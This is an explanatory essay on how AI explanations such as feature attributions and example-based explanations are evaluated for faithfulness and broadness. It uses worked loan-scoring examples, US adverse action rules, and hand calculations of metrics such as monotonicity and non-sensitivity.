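# Scoring AI explanations for faithfulness and broadness, and when a metric can stand in for human judgement

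## Explanations and the two ways of judging them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to make a model's output understandable to people. Many modern models, especially deep neural networks, have so many learned parameters that nobody can work out the reason for an output by inspecting the model. Researchers have therefore built separate methods that produce an explanation after the fact, but they also need to find out whether the explanation is good.

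A bank scores loan applications with a model and refuses anyone who scores below 5. An applicant who earns $40,000 a year and owes $30,000 scores 3, and she asks why. The bank could give her a ranked list of factors, with debt first and income second. Or it could show her three earlier applicants whom it also refused, and perhaps a fourth, much like her but with less debt, whom it accepted. Both answers look reasonable, but she, the bank or a regulator would need a way to find out whether either is true of the model and whether it is useful to her.

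Not every system needs explaining. Few people ask why a machine sorted a letter by postal code, because a mistake does little harm and the machines have a long track record. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the need for explanation to problems that nobody can specify completely. A bank may want a fair model but be unable to write "fair" as a formula, so somebody has to look at the reasons behind the model's decisions, and an explanation that gets those reasons wrong is worse than none.

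### Attributions and examples

The ranked list is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature (a pixel, word or table column) a number for its importance to one prediction. The earlier applicants make up an example-based explanation, which shows data points instead of importance scores. Some of those points are prototypes, chosen to represent a class or a prediction. The fourth applicant is a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the input that receives a different prediction. It shows the rejected applicant what would have got her the loan.

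There are many ways to compute an attribution. Saliency uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Input times gradient multiplies that rate by the feature's value. Integrated gradients requires a baseline, a value that replaces a feature to simulate its absence. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's real and baseline values. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. It uses the simple model's weights as the attributions.

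Suppose the bank's model were simple enough to write down: three times income, minus the square of debt, with both in tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant's score is then 3 × 4 − 3² = 3. With a baseline of zero, the first three methods give these attributions:

| Method | Income | Debt | Larger in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 3 | −6 | Debt |
| Input times gradient | 12 | −18 | Debt |
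| Integrated gradients | 12 | −9 | Income |

The arithmetic is right in every row, and the integrated-gradients row adds up to 3, which is the score itself. LIME, run on copies very close to the applicant, would give values close to the saliency row. So the same model and applicant yield two opposite rankings, even though the model is a one-line formula. Real models offer no such formula to check against. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, notes that in practice different explanation methods can conflict on the same model and the same case.

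Examples leave just as much room for choice. The bank could pick three refused applicants with almost exactly her income and debt, but she would learn only about people like herself. Or it could pick one who earns 20,000 and owes 15,000, one who earns 50,000 and owes 35,000, and one who earns 60,000 and owes 40,000. All three score below 5 under the formula. From these she might work out that a higher income isn't enough if debt rises with it. The accepted applicant, who has the same income as she does and a debt of 20,000, scores 8.

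Whether an explanation is good also depends on who will use it. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because she will act on it and expects the decision to change. The scientist has time to read a long list, can use her own knowledge to rule out false entries, and cares much more about what the list leaves out.

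### With people or without them

Researchers used to settle the question mostly by assertion. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe how some showed that a system helped in an application and concluded that it must be interpretable, while others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short decision trees, and then optimised within that class. Both habits, they write, rest on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation instead, and the field has largely adopted their vocabulary.

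Application-grounded evaluation gives the explanation to its intended users while they do their real task, and measures whether the work goes better. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors making diagnoses; for the bank, the users might be loan officers looking for wrong decisions, or a lawyer building a discrimination case. They also propose a demanding baseline, which is how well an explanation written by a human would have helped the same people. These tests come closest to measuring what people want to know, but they take the most money and effort, because experts' time is expensive and experiments on people need approval.

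Human-grounded evaluation still uses people, but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. A researcher might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what must change in the input to alter it. Choosing the better of two explanations measures what people like, whereas someone who can predict that the bank will refuse the next applicant has learned something about at least part of the model.

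Functionally grounded evaluation uses a program instead of human participants to score explanations against a formal definition of quality. The score might measure how few features the explanation mentions, or how much the model's output changes when someone alters the top-ranked feature. This method is fast and anyone can repeat it, which helps explain why so many such scores exist. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with metrics of this kind and sorted them into 41 groups. Choosing the definition of quality is hard. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask, for example, how a model that uses few features compares with one that uses few prototypes, and counting features alone doesn't show which is simpler.

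Doshi-Velez and Kim intended evaluation with formal proxies to be connected to the other two levels. They want proxy scores to reflect performance in real settings, and they list which proxies suit which applications as an open problem.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does; many papers call it fidelity or correctness. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the bank's model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation she receives lists debt and income. She finds this believable because banks are known to care about debt. She spends two years paying down her debt and applies again, and the bank refuses her again. A faithful explanation would have named the postcode. She might have found it absurd, but a regulator would have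 known from it exactly what to investigate.

Looking more closely at an explanation does not reveal whether the model and the explanation method work. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a photograph as a bird, and a heat map of the image regions that supposedly led to that label. If the heat map looks sensible, the model and the method may both work, or both may be broken, with the model relying on something irrelevant that the method fails to reveal. If the heat map looks odd, one of the two has failed, but the viewer cannot tell which. Judging the model by how the heat map looks can therefore lead someone to trust a flawed model or reject a good one.

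Psychologists have long known that people can find an explanation appealing even when it is poor. Lombrozo (2016), in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, reviews experiments on how people judge explanations, including studies in which researchers added mostly irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts could still tell good explanations from bad ones overall, but less well, because the neuroscience made the bad ones seem less bad. Relying on appeal can still be reasonable. Lombrozo and Liquin (2023), in *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, report that people find an explanation more satisfying when they think it supports useful learning, though they add that such perceptions are imperfect.

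A numerical score can also favour a false explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written a sample from the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript, using 10 measurements of the writing. They could read the tree's true rules, so they knew what a faithful explanation had to contain. When they ran LIME on one sample with its original measurements, it ranked the features that the tree used at the top and got the direction of their influence right. They then overwrote three randomly selected measurements with the nonsensical value −10 and ran LIME again. One of the three was the distance between columns, which the tree does use, and LIME now got directions wrong. Yet R², LIME's score for how well its simple model matches the tree's output around the sample, rose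 from 0.13 to 0.39, so anyone who chose by that score would have chosen the false explanation. The test used a single sample and a weak tree (about 60% accuracy on test data), so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

### Where broadness comes from

Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. A complete printout of the model's parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to the applicant. The other criteria in the metrics literature, simplicity and broadness, come from psychology and philosophy.

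Lombrozo reviews the experiments behind both. In one, a woman named Cheryl has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. A stomach virus, a lapsed exercise routine and mononucleosis would together explain her symptoms, but so would pregnancy alone. Participants strongly favoured pregnancy. They might have chosen it only because three separate causes seldom coincide. Later studies therefore gave participants information about how common the candidate diseases were. A majority still picked the single cause when the two explanations were equally likely, and chose the complex one only when it was ten times as likely. When the experimenters stated each explanation's probability outright, participants chose whichever was likelier.

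The other preference is for breadth, meaning explanations that cover more observations. The evidence for it is weaker, because in most of the experiments the broader explanation was also more probable, so people could have chosen it through ordinary inference. One study avoided this problem by telling participants that the patient definitely had the disease. They still rated a disease that accounted for three symptoms as a better explanation than one that accounted for a single symptom. Asking people to explain also seems to make them look for broad rules. In one experiment, learners studied eight imaginary creatures that belonged to two categories. Those who had to explain why each creature belonged to its category were more likely to find a subtle rule that fitted all eight. Those who only studied or described the creatures tended to stop at an obvious rule that fitted six. When the experimenters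 removed any rule that fitted all the creatures, the explainers kept looking for one and learned more slowly.

Neither preference is universal. Lim (2018) notes in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* that scholars disagree over whether people prefer simple or complex explanations, and Lombrozo herself cites studies in which adults preferred the longer explanation.

In *Dissecting explanatory power*, the philosophers Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010) distinguish five dimensions of a good explanation. Non-sensitivity is how well the explanation holds up when background conditions change. Precision is, roughly, how finely it specifies the thing to be explained. Factual accuracy falls when the explanation idealises. Degree of integration is how closely it connects to other theories. Cognitive salience is how easily a person can follow it and see what it implies. Ylikoski and Kuorikoski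 assess each dimension by the questions an explanation lets someone answer about what would have happened if things had been different. The dimensions often conflict, so improving an explanation on one may weaken it on another.

A broad explanation of a model's decision gives the reason for it and shows how often that reason holds in other cases. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, gives the example of a model that judges whether cars are acceptable. A narrow explanation is that this car is acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot. The broad version adds that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with those features. In a study by Maruf and colleagues that Zukerman cites, participants rated such broad explanations about the same as ones designed to make the outcome less surprising. Zukerman found only two studies that had tested broad explanations of this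 kind.

The philosophical accounts that machine learning inherited assume that explanations are true. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, confirms that Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's account assumes true explanatory information, and remarks that conspiracy theories tend to make rather lovely explanations. Philosophers can set false explanations aside as not worth ranking, but people who use machine learning can't, because a method such as LIME only approximates the model, and the approximation may be poor where someone needs it. Faithfulness therefore had to be added as a separate requirement.

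Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez try to turn simplicity, broadness and faithfulness into quantities that a program can compute. They use four of the five dimensions, leaving out precision, and read degree of integration as how generally an explanation applies, which is closer to Lombrozo's breadth than to the philosophers' links between theories. They also separate the features in which an explanation is expressed (such as single pixels or larger patches of an image) from the method that uses them, since changing either changes the result. For attributions, their metrics compare the ranking of the features with their measured effects, count misplaced zeros, and find how few features must stay fixed to preserve the prediction. For sets of examples, the metrics check how well the model's predictions on the examples match the prediction in question, and how far apart the examples lie. All of these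 metrics are functionally grounded, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez say that they are "not meant to replace user-studies". They want to use them to pick out a small number of explanations worth showing to participants. This saves money only if people would have done worse with the rejected explanations, which the paper's experiments do not test because they involve no participants.

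## Stating what the explanation claims before choosing a metric

An evaluator tests whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model's behaviour, so someone first has to decide what the explanation claims about that behaviour. An attribution is only a list of numbers, which people can interpret in several ways.

The integrated-gradients attribution for the refused loan applicant was 12 for income and −9 for debt. A reader could take these numbers as predictions that her score would rise by 9 if her debt were set to zero and fall by 12 if her income were. Both predictions are exactly right. A reader could also take them as a ranking in which income matters more than debt. That is true if "mattering" means the effect of setting a feature to zero, but false for small changes, because an extra $1,000 of debt moves her score about twice as far as an extra $1,000 of income. Or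 a reader could take the top feature to be enough to produce the decision. That is false here, because with her income kept and her debt set to zero she scores 12, and the bank accepts her.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) builds a framework around this ambiguity for attributions and rationales. A rationale is a set of features marked as important without individual scores, often the top few from an attribution. It has its own ambiguity, since it could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they suffice for it.

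### What goes into a criterion

The framework splits any faithfulness criterion into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the evaluator runs through the model. The assessment rule determines which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. The score is *A*[*ℓ*(*ω*)], where *ω* is a comparison drawn from a chosen distribution, *ℓ* is the assessment rule and *A* is the aggregation rule.

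Infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts changes in the model's output, shows how the split works. Each comparison pairs the input with an altered copy. The assessment is the squared gap between the predicted and the actual change, with a minus sign so that higher means more faithful, and the aggregation is a plain average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this way, and require each rewritten version to rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original did. The eight fall into three families:

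| Family | Claim under test | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution values predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The identified features support a high score by themselves, or disturbing the others leaves the score alone | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

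Comprehensiveness removes the identified features and measures how far the score falls, while sufficiency keeps only those features and measures the same drop. The metrics of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez are not among the eight, but two of them fit the table. Monotonicity checks the order of the attributions, so it is a correspondence test. Effective complexity counts the features that must stay fixed, so it is a retained-support test. An attribution could do well on one and badly on the other even if both metrics work correctly.

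### When two criteria prefer opposite explanations

Two criteria can give different scores but rank explanations in the same order, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers give different readings but the same answer about which room is warmer. Shanklin and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of conflict, rank non-equivalence. Two criteria are rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and some input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders of faithfulness.

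They prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict in this way by constructing a model with four on/off features. With all four on, the score is 20. Switching off just the first feature lowers it by 12; for the others the drops are 3, 2 and 1. When only two features stay on, the score is 1 for the first and second, 7 for the second and third, 6 for the third and fourth, and 5 for the first and fourth. Three attributions compete:

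| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Drop when only the top two stay (low is better) | Drop when the top two go (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First, second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second, third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third, fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores better in one column. The top row gives every feature's solo effect exactly, but its two highest-ranked features have almost no effect without the others. Keeping only the first and second features is the same operation as removing the third and fourth, so the score is 1 either way. That score counts against the top row's attribution under sufficiency and in favour of the bottom row's under comprehensiveness.

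This example has no measurement error, because the model is completely transparent and the arithmetic is exact. More computation therefore wouldn't settle which attribution is the most faithful. The model was built to produce a conflict, though, so the example can't be used to estimate how often real models produce one.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

US creditors face this choice as a matter of law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses an application must either give the applicant the principal reasons, in a document called an adverse action notice, or tell her of her right to ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but the creditor need not say how or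 why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. As Shanklin and colleagues recount, in 2025 the bureau withdrew its guidance on how the duty applies to complex algorithms, but the duty itself remains in force after a 2026 revision of the regulation.

So the notice has to be faithful, but no rule specifies how to choose the reasons. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure for choosing them, developed at Wells Fargo. The model predicts the probability of default, and the procedure works with the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability of no default. It starts from a reference applicant whom the bank would approve, switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values, and records how much each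 switch changes the log-odds. These changes can depend on the order of switching, so the procedure averages them over every possible order. The averages, called Baseline Shapley or B-Shap values, add up to the difference in log-odds between the two applicants, and the factors with the largest values become the reasons in the notice.

In Nair and colleagues' worked example, which uses simulated credit-card data, the bank refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. One refused applicant has a predicted probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. After they group closely related measures, the age of her credit accounts for 59% of the gap and recent credit inquiries for 36%, so those two go into the notice.

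Shanklin and colleagues prove that picking the largest shares is the same as picking the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The variant replaces many different groups of factors with the reference's values and measures how closely the resulting falls in log-odds track the fraction of the notice's factors in each group. A bank that adopts the procedure therefore adopts a correspondence criterion, even if unintentionally.

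#### Compared with whom?

Nair and colleagues write that any reference point will work for their method, which is true arithmetically. They mention very favourable values, medians or other percentiles, the nearest point at which the bank would have said yes, and the nearest such point along features the applicant can change. In the worked example, they use the 75th percentile of each predictor.

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice should explain why the bank refused this applicant instead of approving her, and Congress also wanted such notices to teach people where they fell short. An applicant with a 1.6% predicted risk is far below a 25% threshold, so comparing her with him mostly shows how she differs from an excellent borrower. They also cite an example method in the official interpretation, which compares the applicant with people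 at or slightly above the passing score. However, the interpretation's other example compares her with all applicants, so the case for a nearby reference rests mainly on the purpose of the notice.

Even among references near the threshold, the choice can change the leading reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a credit bureau and drew every reference from applicants who had narrowly passed. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 of these chosen at random, then with the 50 most similar to her according to the model. The switch changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the fitted model with the true one while keeping the references fixed changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of references mattered more than the model's errors in this simulation.

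They picked one applicant because her result shifted unusually far. She has an account more than 90 days overdue and uses 53% of her credit limit. The random references also use 53% on average, so her card borrowing explains almost none of the gap (−0.07) and her late payments dominate (1.87). The similar references have all paid late too but use only 27% of their limits, so card borrowing contributes the most (1.14) and late payments fall to 0.61. Both results describe the model correctly, but they give her different main reasons.

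#### Factors that act together

Shanklin and colleagues also construct a case in which the way B-Shap divides a joint effect between features causes a problem. A short credit history and high utilisation (the fraction of available credit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap splits the joint effect evenly, 2 to history and 2 to utilisation, so a notice that gives two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure was a clerical error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

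Ranking factors by what happens when each is corrected alone doesn't solve the problem. It would put history and utilisation in the notice, but fixing both would still gain her only 4. Shanklin and colleagues give a mirror-image case, in which a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking gives neither factor any weight.

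The three families of criteria can be applied to whole notices from the first case, with the reference's values standing in for corrected factors:

| Reasons in the notice | Total B-Shap share | Fall in log-odds after correcting both | Rise in log-odds from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Delinquency, utilisation | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| History, utilisation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

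The notice citing delinquency and inquiries ranks first in the B-Shap column and in the last column, a retained-support test. The notice citing delinquency and utilisation ranks first in the middle column, a dependence test, and an applicant who wants to succeed next time should prefer it. A lender who wants to account for the gap has a reason to prefer B-Shap, which never counts the joint effect twice. The regulation requires the principal reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, so the lender has to defend its choice on other grounds.

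### Different specifications, bad measures or the wrong goal

People can disagree about a measurement because they have rival concepts of what is being measured, because they specify a shared concept differently, or because their instruments are inaccurate. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness criteria mostly differ in how they specify a shared concept. All eight criteria are based on the model's scores on the original input and on altered inputs, but they differ in what the explanation is taken to assert, which inputs the assertion covers, and how strictly it must hold. Shanklin and colleagues also argue, independently of the eight criteria, that an explanation must make a definite claim to be accurate, and that a bare attribution doesn't make one.

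The argument about definite claims is more convincing, because the framework's entry conditions guarantee much of the agreement among the eight criteria. A criterion qualifies only if it uses the model through its scores on those inputs. This excludes any test based on a rival concept of faithfulness, that an explanation must match the model's internal computation. The framework also excludes tests that retrain the model after deleting features. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their conclusion to criteria for attributions and rationales, but even there it partly reflects which criteria they included.

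The setting sometimes determines which criterion to use. *PowerGraph* (2024) is a benchmark of power-grid data for graph neural networks, which are models whose input is a network of nodes and links. The explanations identify lines that tripped during a cascading failure. *PowerGraph* tests them by removing those lines and measuring how the prediction changes. It rejects the opposite test of keeping only those lines, because a few tripped lines do not make up a power grid.

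A harsher view is that some criteria are poor measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Some failures would remain even if the claim were restated. In a hypergraph, where one link can join many nodes, *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that a removal test can mislead because it may leave important nodes from the explanation in place. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) reports that faithfulness measures become unreliable when a model over-predicts the most common class. A model that gives nearly every input the same label will keep that label whatever is deleted, so almost any explanation looks sufficient and almost none looks necessary.

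Shanklin and colleagues accept that metrics can have these faults, but they treat reliability as a separate question, since a perfectly reliable metric may still test the wrong claim. They also concede that some choices, such as the reference used for removal, could count as either kind of problem. Their thesis explains why two sound criteria can conflict, but it gives no reason to assume that a particular criterion is sound.

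Azzolin and colleagues (2025), whom Shanklin and colleagues also quote, question whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" in at least some graph neural networks. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that trivial explanations score zero for faithfulness on some tasks. A trivial explanation is roughly the smallest part of an input that produces the same prediction by itself. The score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so it is zero whenever either is zero.

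Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one past default, and an applicant has three. Any one of them is enough for a refusal, but deleting it changes nothing because the other two remain. An explanation that cites a single default therefore has perfect sufficiency, no necessity and a combined score of zero. The paper counts this against the explanation. One could equally count it against the formula, because the cited default would have led to a refusal by itself. The applicant would be misled only if she took the explanation to mean that clearing that default would get her the loan. The score is zero because the formula requires the explanation to be both sufficient and necessary, and requiring both is a choice. In any case, the law already requires adverse action notices to be accurate.

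### What to write down first

Attribution methods involve the same kind of choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, and they want studies to report the assumptions behind each one, including its reference. An evaluator needs to know those assumptions as well as the metric's, because a test can favour a method just because they share a baseline. Integrated gradients perfectly predicted the effect of removing the applicant's debt when the method and the test both used a baseline of zero. If the test had replaced her debt with a more typical $20,000, her score would have risen by 5 instead of 9, and the same attribution would have failed.

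Before computing anything, then, an evaluator should answer these questions in writing:

1. Which output needs explaining? A refusal is different from a score of 3, and a probability is different from its log-odds.
2. What does the explanation assert about that output: the size of each feature's effect, the order of the effects, that the output depends on the chosen features, or that those features are enough?
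3. What value replaces a feature, and why that one? For a loan, this means naming the comparison group.
4. Which features have to change together? Utilisation is balance divided by limit, so changing it alone creates a record that no applicant could have.
5. Which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and does its direction matter?
6. How do the separate results become one number, and could a single zero or a few extreme cases decide it?
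7. What result would show that the test has failed, and not the explanation?
8. Who will act on the explanation, and which of the answers above follow from that person's purpose or from a rule? Where nothing settles an answer, the evaluator should run the alternatives and report whether the preferred explanation changes.

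## Testing whether attributions rank features correctly

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez read an attribution as a claim about missing information. A feature's importance, they argue, should be proportional to how wrong the prediction would be, on average, if nobody knew the feature's value. In symbols:

|*aᵢ*| ∝ E[*ℓ*(*y*, *yᵢ*)]

Here *aᵢ* is the attribution of feature *i*, *y* is the original prediction, and *yᵢ* is the prediction after feature *i* changes to a randomly drawn value and the others stay the same. The loss *ℓ* measures how far apart two predictions are (the squared difference, for example), and E is the average over many draws. The right-hand side is the feature's expected error, which both of their faithfulness metrics for attributions use.

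Monotonicity compares the order of the attributions with the order of the expected errors:

1. Drop the signs of the attributions, so that −6 counts as 6.
2. For one feature, draw replacement values, run the model on each, and average the losses. Repeat for every feature.
3. Rank the features by attribution and again by expected error. Tied features share the average of their places.
4. Compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks, which statisticians call Spearman's correlation. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

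The principle behind the metric requires proportional sizes, but the metric checks only order. Attributions of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1 therefore get the same score as 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Non-sensitivity counts the features that have zero attribution or zero expected error, but not both. An explanation that gives some importance to two columns the model ignores, and none to one column the model uses, scores 3. Lower scores are better. The metric counts both kinds of mistake equally, although a loan applicant or a scientist would probably consider one worse than the other.

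Cross-entropy, which the paper suggests as a possible loss, can fail to identify irrelevant features and can rank features in the wrong order. If *y* is the predicted class, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of that class's probability, so it is above zero unless the probability is 100%. If the probability is 80%, hiding a feature that the model ignores leaves the loss at 0.22, so the feature doesn't count as irrelevant. Hiding a feature that lowers the class's probability might raise it to 90%, which cuts the loss to 0.11 and ranks a feature the model uses below one it ignores. A loss that is zero only when the prediction stays the same avoids both problems.

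Software implementations can also change the metric. By default, the version of non-sensitivity in Quantus, a library of evaluation metrics, replaces features with black instead of random values and treats attributions below 0.00001 as zero. Replacing an already black pixel with black changes nothing, so the model may seem not to depend on that pixel.

### Where the replacement values come from

The replacement values can come from the feature's overall distribution or from its distribution given the other features. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow both, calling the independent version "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data".

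The choice between independent and conditional sampling can change the test's result, as the bank's formula from earlier shows. The formula is three times income minus the square of debt, and the applicant's income of $40,000 enters it as 4. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between zero and $80,000. If we hide her income and draw replacements independently of her other features, the expected squared error is 9 × 64/12 = 48. If we add a column with her payslip total, which always equals her income but isn't used by the formula, conditional sampling reduces the expected error to 0 because the payslip reveals her income. The formula still uses income as much as before, but any importance given to income would count as a mistake under non-sensitivity.

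*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) recommends independent sampling for explaining why a model denied a loan, and conditional sampling for finding the causes of a drug response in RNA sequences. It warns that conditional sampling tends to spread importance across correlated features, including ones the model doesn't use. With the single-feature formula, unused features can't gain importance, because redrawing them never changes the output. However, a feature the model does use can lose its importance if another feature duplicates it.

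Independent sampling, however, would pair an income of $75,000 with a payslip of $40,000. That combination never occurs, and nobody knows whether a trained model behaves sensibly on such a record.

### The test function, worked by hand

To check their metrics where the right answer is known, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use a formula in place of a trained model:

*f* = ⅔ exp(*x*₀ + *x*₁) − *x*₃ sin(*x*₂) + *x*₂

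The formula takes six inputs between 0 and 1 but does not depend on *x*₄ or *x*₅. The point to explain is (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), where *f* is about 1.404.

The paper reports the scores but not the expected errors or the loss used to compute them. The numbers in the table below therefore come from an independent hand calculation, which assumes squared error, replacement values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a baseline of zero for integrated gradients.

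With everything else fixed, replacing *x*₃'s value of 0.99 with a random value *t* changes the output by −sin(0.56) × (*t* − 0.99). The square of sin(0.56) is 0.282, and the average of (*t* − 0.99)² is 0.323, so the expected error is 0.282 × 0.323 = 0.091. The same method gives the expected errors for the other features.

| Feature | Saliency | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Expected squared error | Absolute change when set to zero |
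|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₀ | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.513 | 0.292 |
| *x*₁ | 1.37 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.181 | 0.522 |
| *x*₂ | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| *x*₃ | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.27 | 0.091 | 0.526 |
| *x*₄ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Expected error ranks the features in the order *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂, followed by the two ignored features, which tie for last. Saliency gives the same order, except that it ties *x*₀ with *x*₁. Input times gradient puts *x*₀ third, and integrated gradients puts it fourth.

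Spearman's correlation for integrated gradients compares two rankings of the features from 1 (smallest) to 6, with *x*₄ and *x*₅ getting 1.5 each. Subtracting the mean rank of 3.5 from every rank gives two sets of differences. Their products, feature by feature, add up to 10, and the squared differences add up to 17 in each set, so the score is 10/17, or 0.59. Input times gradient scores 14/17, or 0.82. Saliency scores 0.99, short of 1 only because of its tie. All three match the published scores, but we can't tell from this which loss the paper used, because absolute error would put the features in the same order.

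All three methods have a non-sensitivity of 0, because they give zero attribution to exactly the two features the formula ignores. Randomly assigned attributions scored 0.12 for monotonicity and 2 for non-sensitivity.

The two ignored features contribute a lot to the monotonicity scores. Without them, saliency scores 0.95, input times gradient 0.40 and integrated gradients −0.40. By this standard, integrated gradients ranks the other four features closer to the reverse of the correct order than to the correct order, and it reaches 0.59 only because it also identifies the two ignored features as unimportant. A dataset with many useless columns would raise the score of any method that gives them zero, even though non-sensitivity already rewards that.

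#### Changing the replacement to zero

The formula treats *x*₀ and *x*₁ identically because it uses only their sum, but the expected error of *x*₀ is nearly three times that of *x*₁. The value of *x*₀, 0.24, is low, so a random replacement is usually higher, and often much higher after the exponential is applied. Expected squared error is the variance of the output when the feature is unknown, plus the square of the gap between the average output and the original one. The squared gap accounts for about 45% of the total for *x*₀ and about 4% for *x*₁. The metric therefore partly measures how strongly the model uses a feature and partly how unusual the feature's value is in this input.

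Setting features to zero reverses the order of the pair and makes *x*₁ matter more, because 0.48 is further from zero than 0.24. Ranking all six features by the table's last column and scoring the same attributions against that order gives new results. This second calculation isn't in the paper either.

| Attribution | Monotonicity with random replacements | Same correlation with zero replacements |
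|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Input times gradient | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Input times gradient now scores best because the replacement value has changed. The function, the input and the attributions are the same as before.

### Is integrated gradients wrong?

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez say that *x*₀ should rank above *x*₂ and *x*₃. The exponential term contributes more than the other terms over the function's range, so not knowing *x*₀ would leave more uncertainty about the output than not knowing *x*₂ or *x*₃. Integrated gradients ranks *x*₀ below both, so they conclude that it is not faithful.

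One objection is that this test is circular, because integrated gradients is not meant to measure uncertainty. It divides the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at a baseline among the features. Its attributions add up to 0.737, which is exactly *f* at the input minus *f* at zero. Saliency's add up to 2.37 and those of input times gradient to 0.55, so a test of whether attributions add up to that difference would rank integrated gradients first. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls it unreasonable to apply universal metrics to explanations with different goals.

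Their paper does suggest a reply. Discussing infidelity, a metric that needs baselines, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that baselines are "not necessary in general". If the choice of baseline is arbitrary, a measure that doesn't need one looks like the better standard, and when a method that depends on a baseline scores badly, the fault lies with the method.

The reply is weaker than it looks because their formula still needs a distribution for the replacement values, which amounts to many weighted baselines. If all the weight is on zero, the expected squared error equals the square of the change in the last column, so the zero test is a special case of their own metric. A spread of plausible values is often easier to justify than a single zero, but it still needs justification.

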